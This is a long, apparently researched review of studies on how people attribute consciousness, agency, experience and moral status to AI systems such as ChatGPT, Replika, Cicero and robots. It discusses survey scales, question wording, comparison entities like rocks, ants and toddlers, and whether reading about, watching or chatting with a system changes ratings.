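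Those who granted ChatGPT some possibility of consciousness gave an average rating of 37, which is still on the sceptical side of the scale, but others rarely presented the 2023 result that way. The headline of the University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?* (2024) continues "Most people say yes", and the article quotes Colombatto as saying that for most of the public "AI consciousness is already a reality". Live Science opens its report with the claim that most people believe large language models have conscious experiences "just like humans". The result does not support that comparison, because a rating of 2 was enough to count as granting some possibility of consciousness. The Live Science title also refers to "ChatGPT users", though the survey sampled US residents in general.

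Academic papers can also overstate the result. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* accurately reports a survey's finding that most participants attributed "at least some form" of phenomenal consciousness to language models, but cites it to support the claim that conversational AI tends to elicit "high attributions of consciousness". Attribution was common in the survey, but the ratings were mostly low.

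A survey in Poland repeated the approach with 1,736 people and the same scale of 1 to 100. *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?* reports that 74% attributed at least minimal consciousness to ChatGPT, and describes this as closely mirroring the American result. The shares above the minimum are indeed similar, but the percentage alone doesn't show whether Poles see ChatGPT as a little conscious or very conscious. If 74% of people choose 2 or more and the rest choose 1, the average could be anything from about 2 to about 74.

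"High" can also mean higher than expected. The Sentience Institute calls the level of mind perception in its surveys "surprisingly high" because it exceeded predictions the researchers registered in advance. A result can be higher than predicted and still be low on the scale.

### "Conscious" and "aware"

Changing a single word can affect the result more than changing the machine's behaviour. Louis Longin and colleagues compared a person and an AI that did exactly the same things. Most of their work on the question appears in *AI is not as conscious as humans* (2026), published in *Cognition*. The project included five experiments with 1,092 participants in the United Kingdom, according to Exame (2026).

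Participants read short scenarios about an agent that responded weakly or strongly to something around it, such as a sound or another individual's emotional state. Some read about an AI and others about a human. They then rated how conscious, or how aware, the agent was of its surroundings. SciTechDaily reports that stronger responses raised ratings for both humans and AIs. But even the most responsive AI was rated less conscious than the least responsive human. The gap in awareness ratings was much smaller, although Exame notes that humans kept an advantage at the highest levels of responsiveness.

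The design isolates the effect of knowing what kind of thing the agent is. In a comparison of ChatGPT with a human adult, the two differ in almost everything, including what they can do. Here the agents behave the same way, so behaviour can't explain the gap in ratings. Longin and colleagues conclude that people judge consciousness partly in an *essentialist* way, meaning that they think an agent's nature limits how conscious it can be, whatever it does. People's judgements of awareness are closer to *functionalist*, meaning that they depend on what the agent does.

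The essentialist reading fits the results, but the labels "human" and "AI" imply several differences at once. A reader told that the agent is human will assume that it has a body, a childhood and a life beyond the scenario, even if the text mentions none of these. The experiments show that the "AI" label lowers ratings of consciousness, but it is harder to tell which associated belief is responsible. Someone might rate the AI lower because it is made of silicon, because engineers built it for a purpose, or because they have read that experts doubt machine consciousness.

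The similar ratings for awareness may understate the true gap in perceived awareness, because different people rated the humans and the AIs, and each group may have used its own standard. A participant who reads only about AIs may rate one as highly aware for a machine, much as a child can be tall for a five-year-old. This shift in standards would also tend to shrink the gap for consciousness, so it is more impressive that a gap still appeared there.

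A simpler explanation for part of the contrast is that "aware of its surroundings" may mean only that something detects what is nearby, as a burglar alarm does. Ophelia Deroy, one of the researchers, suggests that people may use mental terms for AI because they lack better words. Earlier results fit this explanation. The HRI Scale Database's *Rethinking People's Conception of Mental Life* lists the 40 capacities that Weisman and colleagues studied, and "being conscious" falls in the body group with hunger and pain, while "detecting sounds" falls in the mind group with remembering and reasoning. A participant who thinks of consciousness as something living bodies have, and of awareness as picking up signals, would give the ratings that Longin and colleagues found.

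Neighbouring questions can change how people interpret a word. *Folk attribution of awareness to artificial systems* appears to be an earlier version of this research, with four studies and 719 participants. In the first study, participants rated only awareness, and both humans and machines scored higher the more sensitive they were to their surroundings. In the third, participants rated awareness alongside consciousness, and highly sensitive machines now scored as less aware than equally sensitive humans. The fourth paired awareness with something that was not a mental state, which helps to check whether any second question would have had the same effect. The researchers attribute the difference between the first and third studies to the mention of consciousness, which seems to have led people to read "aware" in a more demanding way.

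Awareness ratings for the same machine could therefore differ between a study that asks about awareness alone and one that asks about awareness and consciousness together. The order of tasks may also matter, although the evidence is weaker. In the 2024 advice experiment, participants who did the advice task before giving their ratings rated ChatGPT's consciousness at 24 on average, compared with 19 for those who gave their ratings first. This difference was barely significant in a conventional test, and a Bayesian analysis of the same data did not support it.

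The written scenarios tell participants that the agent responds to someone's emotional state, whereas someone using a chatbot has to judge this from its replies. Exame points out that the experiments can't show how the same people would react after a long relationship with a chatbot. The scenarios were also about noticing sounds and other features of the surroundings, which differs from what most people see ChatGPT do. The results are therefore weak evidence that people would call a text-only chatbot "aware" as readily as they did the agents in these stories.

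### Choosing between two robots

Researchers can ask participants which of two things has more of a given capacity, instead of asking for a number. In *Mind Perception in HRI* (human-robot interaction), Cucciniello, Sangiovanni and colleagues (2023) used this method to test whether a robot's manner affects the mind people see in it. Their videos showed Pepper, a humanoid robot, giving a man the same attention test in three styles. The friendly Pepper had yellow eyes, spoke informally and encouraged him. The authoritarian one had red eyes, kept its gaze on him and reminded him that time was running out. The neutral one had white eyes, looked away and gave no spoken feedback.

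Each participant watched two of the three videos online. For each of the 18 capacities from *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, the participant then chose which of the two styles reflected it better. The researchers excluded 29 people who could not correctly give the robot's name, which it mentions at the end of each video, and analyzed the remaining 146.

Of the 43 people who compared the authoritarian and neutral styles, 33 chose the authoritarian robot for consciousness and 36 chose it for personality. Chance alone would be very unlikely to produce either result. For hunger, 27 chose the authoritarian robot and 16 the neutral one, a split that chance could easily produce.

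These answers don't show that anyone thought Pepper was conscious or hungry, because participants had to name one of the two styles as hungrier. Someone who is certain that robots feel nothing may pick the authoritarian style because it seems livelier, and someone who thinks Pepper really does get hungry may pick it for the same reason.

Eleven of the 18 capacities belong to experience, and a style earned one point each time a participant chose it for one of those 11. The authoritarian style averaged 6.30 points and the neutral style 4.70. The two scores must add up to 11 for every participant, whether they think robots have rich emotional lives or none at all, so the total does not measure how much feeling people see in robots.

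The mathematics of paired comparisons leads to the same conclusion. A common model gives each target a strength and says that the probability of choosing target A over target B is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

where a and b are the strengths of the two targets. Only the difference between them appears in the formula. If a is 1 and b is 0, people choose A about 73% of the time, and the same is true if a is 9 and b is 8. No number of comparisons between these two targets could reveal which pair of strengths is right.

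The original survey by Gray and colleagues had the same limit in a milder form. Respondents could answer "both equally", so they didn't have to invent a difference. But they could give that answer whether they thought neither character felt anything or both felt a great deal. The 13 characters included a dead woman, whom most people would place near the bottom, which gives the other positions some meaning. Cucciniello and colleagues had no such reference point because they compared Pepper only with itself.

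A forced choice is still a reasonable way to answer the question Cucciniello and colleagues asked. It can reveal small differences that would disappear on a rating scale where nearly everyone answers close to zero. It also avoids the problem that some people tend to give high ratings and others low ones. But the results become misleading when someone leaves out the comparison. Cucciniello and colleagues report that participants considered the authoritarian robot more capable of fear, pain and rage than the friendly one. Without "than the friendly one", that sounds like evidence that people think robots can suffer. Adding a "neither" option, or one ordinary rating of each robot, would show whether people think so.

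### Yes or no, steps and sliders

Answering "yes" to a yes-or-no question such as "Is ChatGPT sentient?" commits the respondent, at least on the face of it, to a claim about ChatGPT itself. The resulting percentage is also easy to understand. But the answer doesn't show degree, and each person decides how much is enough for a "yes", so two people with the same faint suspicion could answer differently.

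Many surveys use a *Likert scale*, which has a small number of labelled steps, often running from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The labels help people give answers that mean roughly the same thing, but researchers usually combine several steps to report a percentage. For example, the 71% of AIMS respondents who agreed in 2023 that sentient AIs deserve to be treated with respect include people who only "somewhat agree". Respondents could also agree with this statement without believing that any sentient AIs exist.

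Sliders that run from 0 to 100 let people express small differences, which matters when most ratings of a machine are low. But a slider also makes it easy to choose a number above zero. The ten invented ratings show how the same opinions would look on scales with fewer steps, assuming each person picks the nearest step.

| Answer scale | People above the lowest answer |
|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 7 of 10 |
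| Seven steps, 0 to 6 | 5 of 10 |
| Five steps, 0 to 4 | 3 of 10 |
| Yes or no, with "yes" from 50 upwards | 0 of 10 |

On the seven-step scale, each step covers about 17 points of the original scale, so the two people at 5 round down to zero. On the five-step scale, the two people at 10 do too. Real people may not round this neatly, and someone with a slight doubt might choose the first step above zero to register it. The example still shows why the share of people who attribute "some" mind to a machine is hard to compare between studies that used different scales. The number of steps affects the mean less. Converted back to a scale of 100, the mean of the ten ratings is still 10 with seven steps but falls to 7.5 with five.

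The best scale depends on the study's purpose. Ladak and colleagues needed to place many different entities on one scale, and sliders let them report that several AIs scored about as low as a rock for experience. A yes-or-no question would have shown little about the differences between an ant, a dog and a human adult, since nearly everyone would say all three can feel.

### Definitions, uncertainty and probability

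Defining a term makes it more likely that respondents are all answering the same question, and the researcher at least knows which meaning they were given. This is especially useful for consciousness, because ordinary people, according to Live Science, do not understand it the way neuroscientists and psychologists do. Without a definition, one respondent may take "conscious" to mean awake and responsive, while another takes it to mean having an inner life.

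However, the examples in a definition can influence people's answers. The University of Waterloo's summary describes consciousness as having subjective experiences "such as feelings and memories". People might well think that ChatGPT has memories, because it can refer to earlier parts of a conversation. Colombatto and colleagues counted memory as a sign of intelligence, and their participants rated ChatGPT much higher for intelligence than for experience. A definition that mentioned memories could therefore lead more people to answer "yes" than one that mentioned only suffering. Researchers can measure this effect by giving different definitions to randomly chosen groups. They can also check that people understand a definition by asking them to apply it to an easy case, such as a thermostat.

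A "not sure" option separates people who have an opinion from people who don't. In the AIMS wave from late 2024, 38% of the census-matched sample were not sure whether sentient AIs exist, more than twice the share who said "yes". On a slider, these people would have had to choose a number. Some might have chosen a low number because they doubted that sentient AIs exist. Others might have chosen 50 because they had no idea, and the researcher could not have distinguished them from people who think a machine is half conscious.

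The result also depends on whether unsure respondents are counted. In the whole census-matched sample, 17% said that sentient AIs exist. Among the 62% who gave a definite answer, the figure was 27%. Both figures are correct, but readers need to know which group each one describes. For its questions about agreement, AIMS reports percentages that leave out people who chose "no opinion".

A drawback of offering "not sure" is that some people will choose it to avoid having to think, and the number who do so may vary between groups. In the Prolific sample, 64% had talked to a robot or AI and 25% were unsure. In the census-matched sample, 29% had talked to one and 38% were unsure. The Prolific respondents may have found it easier to form an opinion because they were more familiar with these systems, or people who regularly answer surveys may be more used to giving one.

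A probability question makes it clear that people should rate how likely an AI is to be conscious, rather than how conscious it is. The other formats leave this ambiguous. Suppose two people both rate ChatGPT's consciousness at 20 out of 100. One thinks there is a 20% chance that it is as conscious as a human, and otherwise it isn't conscious at all. The other is certain that it is conscious, but only dimly. Colombatto and Fleming's labels allow both readings, because "clearly" suggests confidence, while a 100-point scale suggests degree. Live Science described the ends of the scale as absolute confidence one way or the other, although participants may not all have read them that way.

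Two questions would distinguish someone who sees a 20% chance that ChatGPT has as much conscious experience as a human from someone who is certain that it has very little. The first would ask how likely ChatGPT is to have any conscious experience, from 0% to 100%, and the second would ask how much it would have if it had any. The answers would also be useful in practice, because someone who sees a small chance of great suffering may want different precautions from someone who is sure of a faint discomfort.

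When a survey asks for a probability, many people answer "50%" to mean that they don't know, so the question works better with a "not sure" option. People also find it hard to express very small chances, and a slider that moves in whole percentage points has nothing between 0% and 1%. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a thousand has to choose either 0% or 1%, which is ten times too high.

Results also depend on whether a question asks about AI today, AI in the future or what is possible in principle. In the 2024 AIMS wave, 11% of the Prolific sample said that sentient AIs exist and 41% said that they are possible, compared with 17% and 35% of the census-matched sample. The Prolific respondents were more sceptical about today's machines but more open to the idea in principle. In a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, cited in *AI and Consciousness*, 25% expected AI consciousness within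 ten years and 70% expected it by 2100. A person can think that ChatGPT has almost no chance of being conscious and still expect conscious machines in her lifetime, so whether a survey counts her as a sceptic or a believer depends on which period it asks about.

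## Which AI systems have been studied, and what have they been compared with?

Ladak and colleagues surveyed people about the minds they see in AI systems because most earlier studies had tested one system, a handful of them, or "AI" in the abstract. Participants rated ChatGPT level with a rock for feeling, and Cicero, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy, level with a toddler for agency. Either result is easy to misread without knowing what else participants rated and which questions they answered.

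### Fourteen AI systems and twelve other things

Ladak and colleagues recruited US residents through Prolific, with a sample that matched the population on age, sex and ethnicity. Of the 1,108 people who finished the survey, 975 passed all four attention checks. Each person rated 13 of the 26 entities, chosen at random, so each entity received about 490 ratings.

Four of the 14 AI systems work mainly through text: ChatGPT, the companion chatbot Replika, the mental-health chatbot Wysa, and AgentGPT, which breaks a goal into subtasks and works through them. Alexa and Siri are voice assistants, and DALL-E generates images. AlphaZero plays chess, Go and shogi, and Cicero plays a game that requires negotiating with other players and sometimes deceiving them. The other five have physical bodies: the Roomba vacuum cleaner, the four-legged industrial robot Spot, the robot puppy Jennie, the humanoid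 robot Sophia and a Tesla with Full Self-Driving. For comparison, participants also rated a plate, a rock, a hard drive, a river, a corporation, an ant, a crab, a chicken, a cat, a chimpanzee, a toddler and an adult human.

The researchers wanted well-known systems from many categories, without near duplicates. They left out Claude and Gemini because both serve similar purposes to ChatGPT. This sensibly kept the survey short, but it leaves open whether people see the three differently. There is some reason to check, because participants rated Replika slightly higher than ChatGPT for experience, even though both are chatbots built on large language models.

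Participants saw each entity's name, an image and a two-sentence description, then answered eight questions, two for each of the four scores. The agency questions covered goals and self-control, and the experience questions covered pain and pleasure. For moral agency, the researchers asked how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person, and how much the entity would deserve to be held morally responsible for a bad outcome. For moral patiency, they asked how wrong it would be to harm the entity, and how much moral concern it deserves.

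| Score | Lowest of all 26 | Lowest AI | Highest AI | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Rock, 4.0 | Jennie, 21.9 | Cicero, 39.4 | 93.7 |
| Experience | Plate, 3.6 | Roomba, 4.9 | Jennie, 16.9 | 96.9 |
| Moral agency | Plate, 9.3 | Roomba, 23.2 | Full Self-Driving car, 54.6 | 94.3 |
| Moral patiency | Rock, 11.7 | Roomba, 18.4 | Jennie, 35.9 | 95.4 |

Jennie, a robot puppy, ranked last among the AI systems for agency and first for experience. People apparently thought it might feel a little but would hardly plan at all. ChatGPT ranked in the middle for agency, below Cicero, AlphaZero, Sophia, Spot, AgentGPT and the Tesla.

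The descriptions probably account for part of this order. Participants read that AgentGPT can "achieve complex goals" and that Cicero can use deceptive strategies to compete with the best human players. ChatGPT's description mentions only conversation, answering questions and providing information. One of the two agency questions is about working towards goals, so AgentGPT's description nearly answers it. Participants were also unfamiliar with several of the systems, so they had little other information to use. The pictures mattered much less, since it made almost no difference which of an entity's three images a person saw.

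Jennie, Replika, Sophia, Wysa, AlphaZero and Cicero scored reliably higher on experience than all three inanimate objects. ChatGPT, AgentGPT and Siri did not differ reliably from a rock or a hard drive, and ChatGPT did not differ reliably from a Roomba either. Each entity received about 490 ratings, enough to detect fairly small differences, so any real gap between ChatGPT and the rock is probably small.

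### Why the entities do not form a ladder

Participants gave the ant more agency than all 14 AI systems, by at least half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers spread). Cicero, one of those systems, did not differ reliably from the toddler, so the ant must have scored above the toddler as well. The comparison entities therefore do not rise steadily in agency from objects through insects, birds and mammals to people.

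The chicken had the lowest agency of the five animals. Cicero, AlphaZero, AgentGPT, Sophia and the Tesla did not differ reliably from it.

Someone could give this order and still think a toddler far cleverer than an ant, because the agency questions were about goals and self-control, and toddlers tend to have little self-control. The ant's description includes building nests, transporting food and defending its colony, which all sound like work towards a goal. The chicken's includes laying eggs and taking part in social hierarchies.

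People grant Cicero as much agency as a toddler but less than an ant, and both comparisons use the same mean of 39.4. Reporting only the comparison with a toddler would therefore give the opposite impression from reporting only the one with an ant.

The order changes again for experience. Every animal, even the ant, which scored lowest of the animals, scored far above every AI system. The toddler scored close to Cicero on agency but near the top on experience. The corporation scored high on agency but low on experience, only slightly above Jennie. No single animal or object can show "how much mind" people see in an AI system, because its position relative to the system depends on the capacity being rated.

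### The moral ratings

Participants gave the AI systems higher moral scores than the systems' mind scores would suggest. For moral agency, the Tesla did not differ reliably from a chimpanzee, nor ChatGPT from a cat, but the corporation and the adult human scored far above every AI system. The AI systems scored lower for moral patiency, where all 14 were below the ant and the Roomba did not differ reliably from a hard drive. The four AI systems with the highest patiency scores, Jennie, Sophia, Spot and the Tesla, all have bodies.

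Ladak and colleagues estimated how moral agency depends on perceived mind across the 14 AI systems. Rounded, their equation is

moral agency = 31.5 + 0.28 × agency + 0.26 × experience

Someone who rates an AI system at zero for both agency and experience would be expected to rate its moral agency at about 31, far above the plate's 9.3. Rating its agency ten points higher would raise the expected moral agency rating by only 2.8 points. Together, agency and experience explained 11% of the variation in moral agency ratings and 18% of the variation in moral patiency ratings. For moral patiency, experience had more than twice the weight of agency (0.43 against 0.20).

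Cicero was rated highest of the AI systems for agency but beat only the Roomba and AlphaZero for moral agency, which shows how loosely the two are linked. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people also consider how much harm a system could do. A car can kill someone and a mental-health chatbot can hurt a vulnerable user, whereas a system playing a board game can do little harm. The wording of the questions may also contribute. Some participants asked how wrong it would be for a Tesla to harm a person may have thought about how bad a road accident is, without seeing the car as a moral agent. Others may have had Tesla the company in mind. An additional analysis suggested that blame for owners and developers is unlikely to explain the results, though the researchers accept that two questions can't fully separate the machine from its owners and developers.

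### Robots and assistants before ChatGPT

An earlier study by Jacobs and colleagues (2022) used a similar design with older systems. According to Ladak and colleagues, participants saw pictures and short descriptions of Alexa, Siri, the Roomba, Sophia, the humanoid robot Atlas, the telepresence robot Beam, and two systems called Maslo and Sphero. They also rated other entities, ranging from bacteria to chimpanzees. Sophia and Atlas, the two systems that look most human, scored highest for both agency and experience. The Roomba scored lowest for experience. Beam scored lowest for agency, which makes sense because it is essentially a mobile screen for video calls.

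All eight systems scored above a human fetus but below a frog for agency, and below the fetus for experience. In the 2007 survey by Gray and colleagues, by contrast, the robot Kismet scored between a young chimpanzee and a five-year-old child.

A study's design can greatly change where a robot ranks relative to animals. In the 2007 survey, agency included the social skills that Kismet's description emphasised, and the scores came from direct comparisons between characters. Choices like these seem a more likely explanation for the change over those years than people forming a lower opinion of robots.

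In 2022, Hwang and Won reported a much smaller study, *AI in your mind*, in which 36 US university students drew and rated Alexa, Siri, Google Assistant, "AI", a robot, a computer and themselves. The students rated every AI target above the computer and below themselves on both agency and experience. A sample of 36 is enough to reveal large differences like these, but too small to establish a subtle one, such as between Alexa and Siri. Drawing also makes participants decide what "AI" looks like, and someone who draws a humanoid robot may then rate that robot.

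Researchers then began to include language models. Scott and colleagues showed people short videos of GPT-3, Alexa and a robot vacuum cleaner. Jacobs and colleagues asked participants to rate ChatGPT before and after seeing three of its replies. Oliver Jacobs's doctoral thesis, *Artificial minds and real beliefs* (2025), describes eleven experiments he ran between 2020 and 2024. ChatGPT appeared in the middle of that period, so even one researcher's results can reflect two quite different public ideas of what AI is.

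Other studies cover a wide range of machines but few language models. In *Wall-E vs. Terminator*, 300 people rated all 251 robots in a database built for research on human-like appearance. The robots generally scored higher for agency than for experience. In *AI Perception*, Tsourgianni and Harris (2023) tested targets from drones and self-driving cars to AI that recommends films or writes poems. "AI that writes poems" describes a function, so participants may have imagined anything from a simple rhyming program to a chatbot.

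### ChatGPT above infants and animals

*Theory of Mind about Large Language Models* (Stone, 2025), a conference poster, reports a result that seems to contradict the low agency scores. Its 529 participants rated ChatGPT above infants, animals and robots, but not above adults, on a factor called "Thinking". They rated it below everything except robots on a factor called "Experience". Stone also varied whether a news story described language models in human terms or as computation, which had no effect on the ratings.

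The two studies' results differ most for animals. Ladak and colleagues found that participants gave all of the AI systems less agency than an ant, while Stone found that ChatGPT ranked above animals. The results also differ for robots, since Ladak and colleagues' participants gave ChatGPT less agency than Sophia and Spot.

Different questions could produce this conflict even if participants in both studies held the same views. Stone's abstract does not list the questions behind "Thinking", but the name suggests capacities such as remembering and reasoning. Ladak and colleagues asked only about goals and self-control. The invented ratings below show how the conflict could arise.

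| Target | Remembering | Communicating | Planning | Self-control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80 | 80 | 30 | 20 |
| Ant | 30 | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| Infant | 20 | 20 | 5 | 5 |

From the same ratings, a researcher who averages planning and self-control gets 25 for ChatGPT and 45 for the ant, while one who averages remembering and communicating gets 80 for ChatGPT and 35 for the ant. Averaging all four capacities gives ChatGPT 52.5 and the ant 40.

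Ladak and colleagues kept only two of the original agency capacities that Weisman and colleagues list, goals and self-restraint, and left out the ones at which a chatbot looks strongest, such as memory and communication. The two they kept may not belong together, since they fell into different factors in Weisman and colleagues' results. Answers to the two questions were correlated (Cronbach's alpha was 0.83), but that tends to happen anyway when the targets range from rocks to adults.

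How an AI system ranks also depends on which humans and animals it is compared with. It can easily score higher than an infant on thinking, because a newborn can't yet talk or solve problems. The youngest human in Ladak and colleagues' survey was a toddler, described as able to walk and to talk in simple sentences. Animals vary even more. In the same survey, every AI system scored far below the chimpanzee for agency, but several matched the chicken. ChatGPT would therefore look better next to a chicken than next to a chimpanzee, even if its own score stayed the same.

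Both explanations are plausible, and the published results can't show how much each contributes. To test this directly, researchers could ask the same people both sets of questions about ChatGPT, an ant and an infant.

The two studies largely agree on experience. In both, ChatGPT scored far below animals and humans, and close to robots. This agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone because the studies asked different questions and compared ChatGPT with different entities.

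### What each comparison can test

Inanimate objects show where the bottom of the scale is in practice. The rock scored 11.7 for moral patiency, so an AI system with a score of 18 is only about six points above something that almost nobody thinks can suffer. A hard drive is electronic and stores information, so comparing it with a chatbot helps to show whether people see a mind in the chatbot or are just responding to it as a computer. All 14 AI systems scored reliably above the hard drive for agency, which suggests that participants were responding to more than electronics. Hwang and Won used a computer for the same purpose.

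Animals are useful comparisons because people think they feel to different degrees. By including an insect, a bird and a mammal, researchers can see whether a chatbot's score for experience is closer to an ant's or a cat's. In Ladak and colleagues' survey, however, even the highest-scoring AI system was far below the ant, so comparisons with animals could not reveal much about differences between AI systems. A plant or a bacterium might fill some of the gap between the hard drive and the ant, and Jacobs and colleagues did include bacteria.

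Comparing AI systems with infants and fetuses helps researchers separate perceived feeling from perceived planning. Most people think a baby can feel pain long before it can make a plan, whereas they see a chess program as able to plan but largely unable to feel. If people rate a chatbot above an infant for thinking and below it for experience, as in Stone's study, the difference can't come from a general tendency to give machines low ratings. A toddler is a less suitable comparison because it already talks, explores and pursues small aims.

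A corporation has goals and makes plans but has no body, much like a chatbot. Ladak and colleagues found that the AI systems had a similar profile to the corporation, with agency above experience, but at lower levels. They suggest that people may come to see AI more like corporations as it advances. A weakness of the comparison is that a corporation consists of people, so participants who attribute some capacity for pain to it may be thinking of its employees, and those who hold it responsible may be thinking of its directors. People also see a charity differently from a company that sells weapons, so "corporation" is not a fixed reference point.

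Participants gave the river very little agency or experience but a high score for moral patiency, presumably because they care about nature and the people and animals that depend on it. A high moral patiency score for a robot therefore doesn't show that people think it has feelings, since some participants may just dislike the idea of someone destroying an expensive machine.

Adult humans serve as the upper reference point, with means of 93.7 for agency and 96.9 for experience. Some participants rate even a person below 100, perhaps because they know adults who lack self-control. Other studies, such as Hwang and Won's, use the participant's own self as the upper reference point, which may shift. Jacobs found that people rated their own agency and experience higher after exposure to language models. If a study measured a chatbot only by its distance from the self, that gap could grow even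 if the chatbot's rating stayed the same.

### Do people underrate animals and overrate chatbots?

Using animals as a reference point assumes that people judge animals reasonably well, which Chiarella and colleagues dispute in *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* (2026). They describe a "double bias", in which people grant animals less consciousness than the evidence supports and grant language models more. People see dogs as more conscious than pigs, for instance, although the evidence for emotional and social capacities is comparable. They are also reluctant to see non-mammals as conscious, even though octopuses learn to avoid places where they were hurt and seek out pain relief.

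Chiarella and colleagues' proposed explanation relies on a distinction between phenomenal consciousness and *access consciousness*, the availability of information for reasoning, reporting and controlling action. Fluent language and talk about oneself are cues of access consciousness. The researchers think that once a chatbot has produced these cues, people readily assume that it has experiences too, but are less ready to infer experiences from the cries and injuries of an animal that can't talk. They call this the *gate effect*.

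The double bias concerns the distance between people's ratings and the evidence. If it were a claim about rankings, it would conflict with the survey data, because Ladak and colleagues' participants rated every animal, including the ant, far above ChatGPT for pain and pleasure. Someone who gives an octopus 50 and a chatbot 10 could still be underrating the octopus and overrating the chatbot. To show this, researchers would need to know the right ratings, and scientists disagree about those for both animals and machines.

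The gate effect is easier to test, because it predicts that seeing a system as a good thinker leads people to credit it with feelings. Stone's result counts against a simple version, since participants rated ChatGPT above animals for thinking but below them for experience. A weaker version could still be true, in which fluent language slightly raises a chatbot's very low score for experience. Ladak and colleagues' survey is a poor test because participants read about ChatGPT without seeing anything it had written.

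A small study by Kang and colleagues in South Korea also suggests that people respond to something more specific than fluent language when they judge whether a chatbot is conscious. According to *AI and Consciousness*, participants rated a chatbot as more conscious when its replies showed signs of self-reflection and emotion, and less conscious when they displayed knowledge.

Chiarella and colleagues propose experiments but present no new data. Researchers would, for example, describe an octopus in distress to some participants and a chatbot talking about its past to others, then measure how much each cue changes the ratings. This would test the gate effect more directly than any ranking of ants and chatbots.

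### Which systems and versions the studies cover

The table below lists the main studies that asked people about particular machines or about AI in general. It gives the publication date when the date of data collection is missing. "None" under comparison entities means that participants rated only the AI.

| Study | Data collected | AI targets | Model version | Comparison entities | Presentation |
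|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray and colleagues | Published 2007 | Kismet | Not applicable | 12 characters, including a frog, a baby and God | Pictures and descriptions, in pairs |
| Weisman and colleagues, first study | Published 2017 | A robot | Not applicable | A beetle | Photograph and label |
| Jacobs and colleagues, robots and assistants | Published 2022 | Alexa, Siri, Roomba, Sophia, Atlas, Beam, Maslo, Sphero | Not stated | Bacteria, a frog, a fetus, a chimpanzee and others | Picture and description |
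| Hwang and Won | Published 2022 | Alexa, Siri, Google Assistant, "AI", a robot | Not stated | A computer, the participant | Participants' own drawings |
| Scott and colleagues | Published 2023 | GPT-3, Alexa, a robot vacuum cleaner | GPT-3 | The three systems with one another | Short videos |
| Colombatto and Fleming | July 2023 | ChatGPT | None given to participants | None | Description |
| Colombatto and colleagues | July–August 2024 | ChatGPT | None given to participants | None | Description, with a separate advice task |
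| AIMS | November–December 2024 | Robots and AIs in general | Not applicable | None for this question | Direct question |
| Ladak and colleagues | Published April 2025 | 14 systems, including ChatGPT | Not stated | 12, from a plate to an adult human | Picture and description |
| Stone | Presented October 2025 | ChatGPT, robots | Not in the abstract | Infants, animals, adults | News story |
| *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* | Published 2026 | Generative AI that participants use | Not stated | None | Participants' own experience |

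Researchers gave only a product name for every language model in the table except GPT-3, so these studies can't show whether people saw more mind in ChatGPT after a particular update.

The last row comes from *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), which studied how mock jurors assign fault when generative AI causes harm. After the main task, the researchers asked participants to forget the hypothetical systems in the scenarios and think about those they use in their own lives, "such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, etc." Participants then answered two questions about agency and two about experience on sliders from 0 to 100, much as in Ladak and colleagues' survey.

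This approach lets people rate something they know. But participants had just completed three phases of a study on AI and legal fault, which may still have affected their ratings even though they were told to forget it. The scores are also hard to interpret because participants didn't rate a rock, an ant or an adult for comparison. And because each participant chose which systems to think about, the average can combine ratings of Claude with ratings of an old version of ChatGPT.

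We found no studies in which people rate a named model released in 2026. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, researchers described AI systems to participants as autonomous or sentient, so participants were responding to a stated property rather than a product. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026) measures the share of a user's messages in a conversation that treat the assistant as having a mind, such as "What do you think?" But the users were simulated, so the results describe how language models write when they play people.

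## Does it matter whether people read about a system, watch it or talk to it?

Someone who has read two sentences about ChatGPT and someone who has just talked to it for 15 minutes would answer the same question about its feelings from different evidence. The experiments don't show that people see steadily more mind in a chatbot the closer they come to using it. Reading well-chosen replies has sometimes raised ratings more than a live conversation has, and some people who had just worked with a chatbot's answers thought it less clever than did people who hadn't.

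The table orders the methods by how close they come to real use.

| What participants get | What researchers control | What they lose |
|---|---|---|
| A bare name | The wording of the question | Any knowledge of what participants picture when they read the name |
| A vignette | Every stated fact about the system | The system's actual behaviour |
| A video | What everyone sees and hears, and for how long | The participant's chance to try the system |
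| A transcript | The exact words of the system's replies | The sense of being spoken to, since someone else wrote the prompts |
| A short live chat | The system, the time limit and the instructions | A conversation that is the same for everyone |
| Long-term use | Very little, unless they decide who uses the system | Users with comparable histories |

### Telling people what a machine is like

A vignette lets researchers change one fact about a system and hold the rest constant, as Longin and colleagues did when they compared a person and an AI that behaved identically. It also lets people judge machines that nobody has built. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, for example, Pauketat and colleagues described an imaginary "smart artificial assistant" called Corion as autonomous, sentient, both or neither.

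The research began with three pilot studies of 374 people in total. In the first, 124 people defined autonomy and sentience in their own words. Another 100 ranked the capacities that belong to each, and 150 tried out the descriptions. Participants connected autonomy with independence, decision-making and control, and sentience with feeling, thinking and awareness. They also counted free will as part of both, so the two ideas overlap in ordinary use.

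Across four experiments, 2,702 people read about an AI called Corion. In the autonomous version, Corion could turn itself on at any time, and when a cool breeze lowered the temperature of the room, it switched from doing calculations to reading about wind and heat. In the sentient version, it took intense pleasure in the same breeze. The comparison groups read matching statements that denied each property. Everyone then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime while its colleagues stopped working. Finally, they rated Corion and AI in general.

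The first two experiments each tested one property. The table gives the results as *Cohen's d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. If ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points and two group averages differ by 10 points, d is 0.5.

| Rating | Autonomous or not (254 people) | Sentient or not (256 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Corion's autonomy | 3.20 | 1.64 |
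| Corion's sentience | 1.30 | 2.91 |
| Corion's mind, from six questions | 1.47 | 2.14 |
| How people should treat AIs | 0.44 | 0.24, not significant |
| Whether fairness applies to AIs | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Harm expected from AI | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Support for bans on advanced AI | 0.12, not significant | 0.30 |

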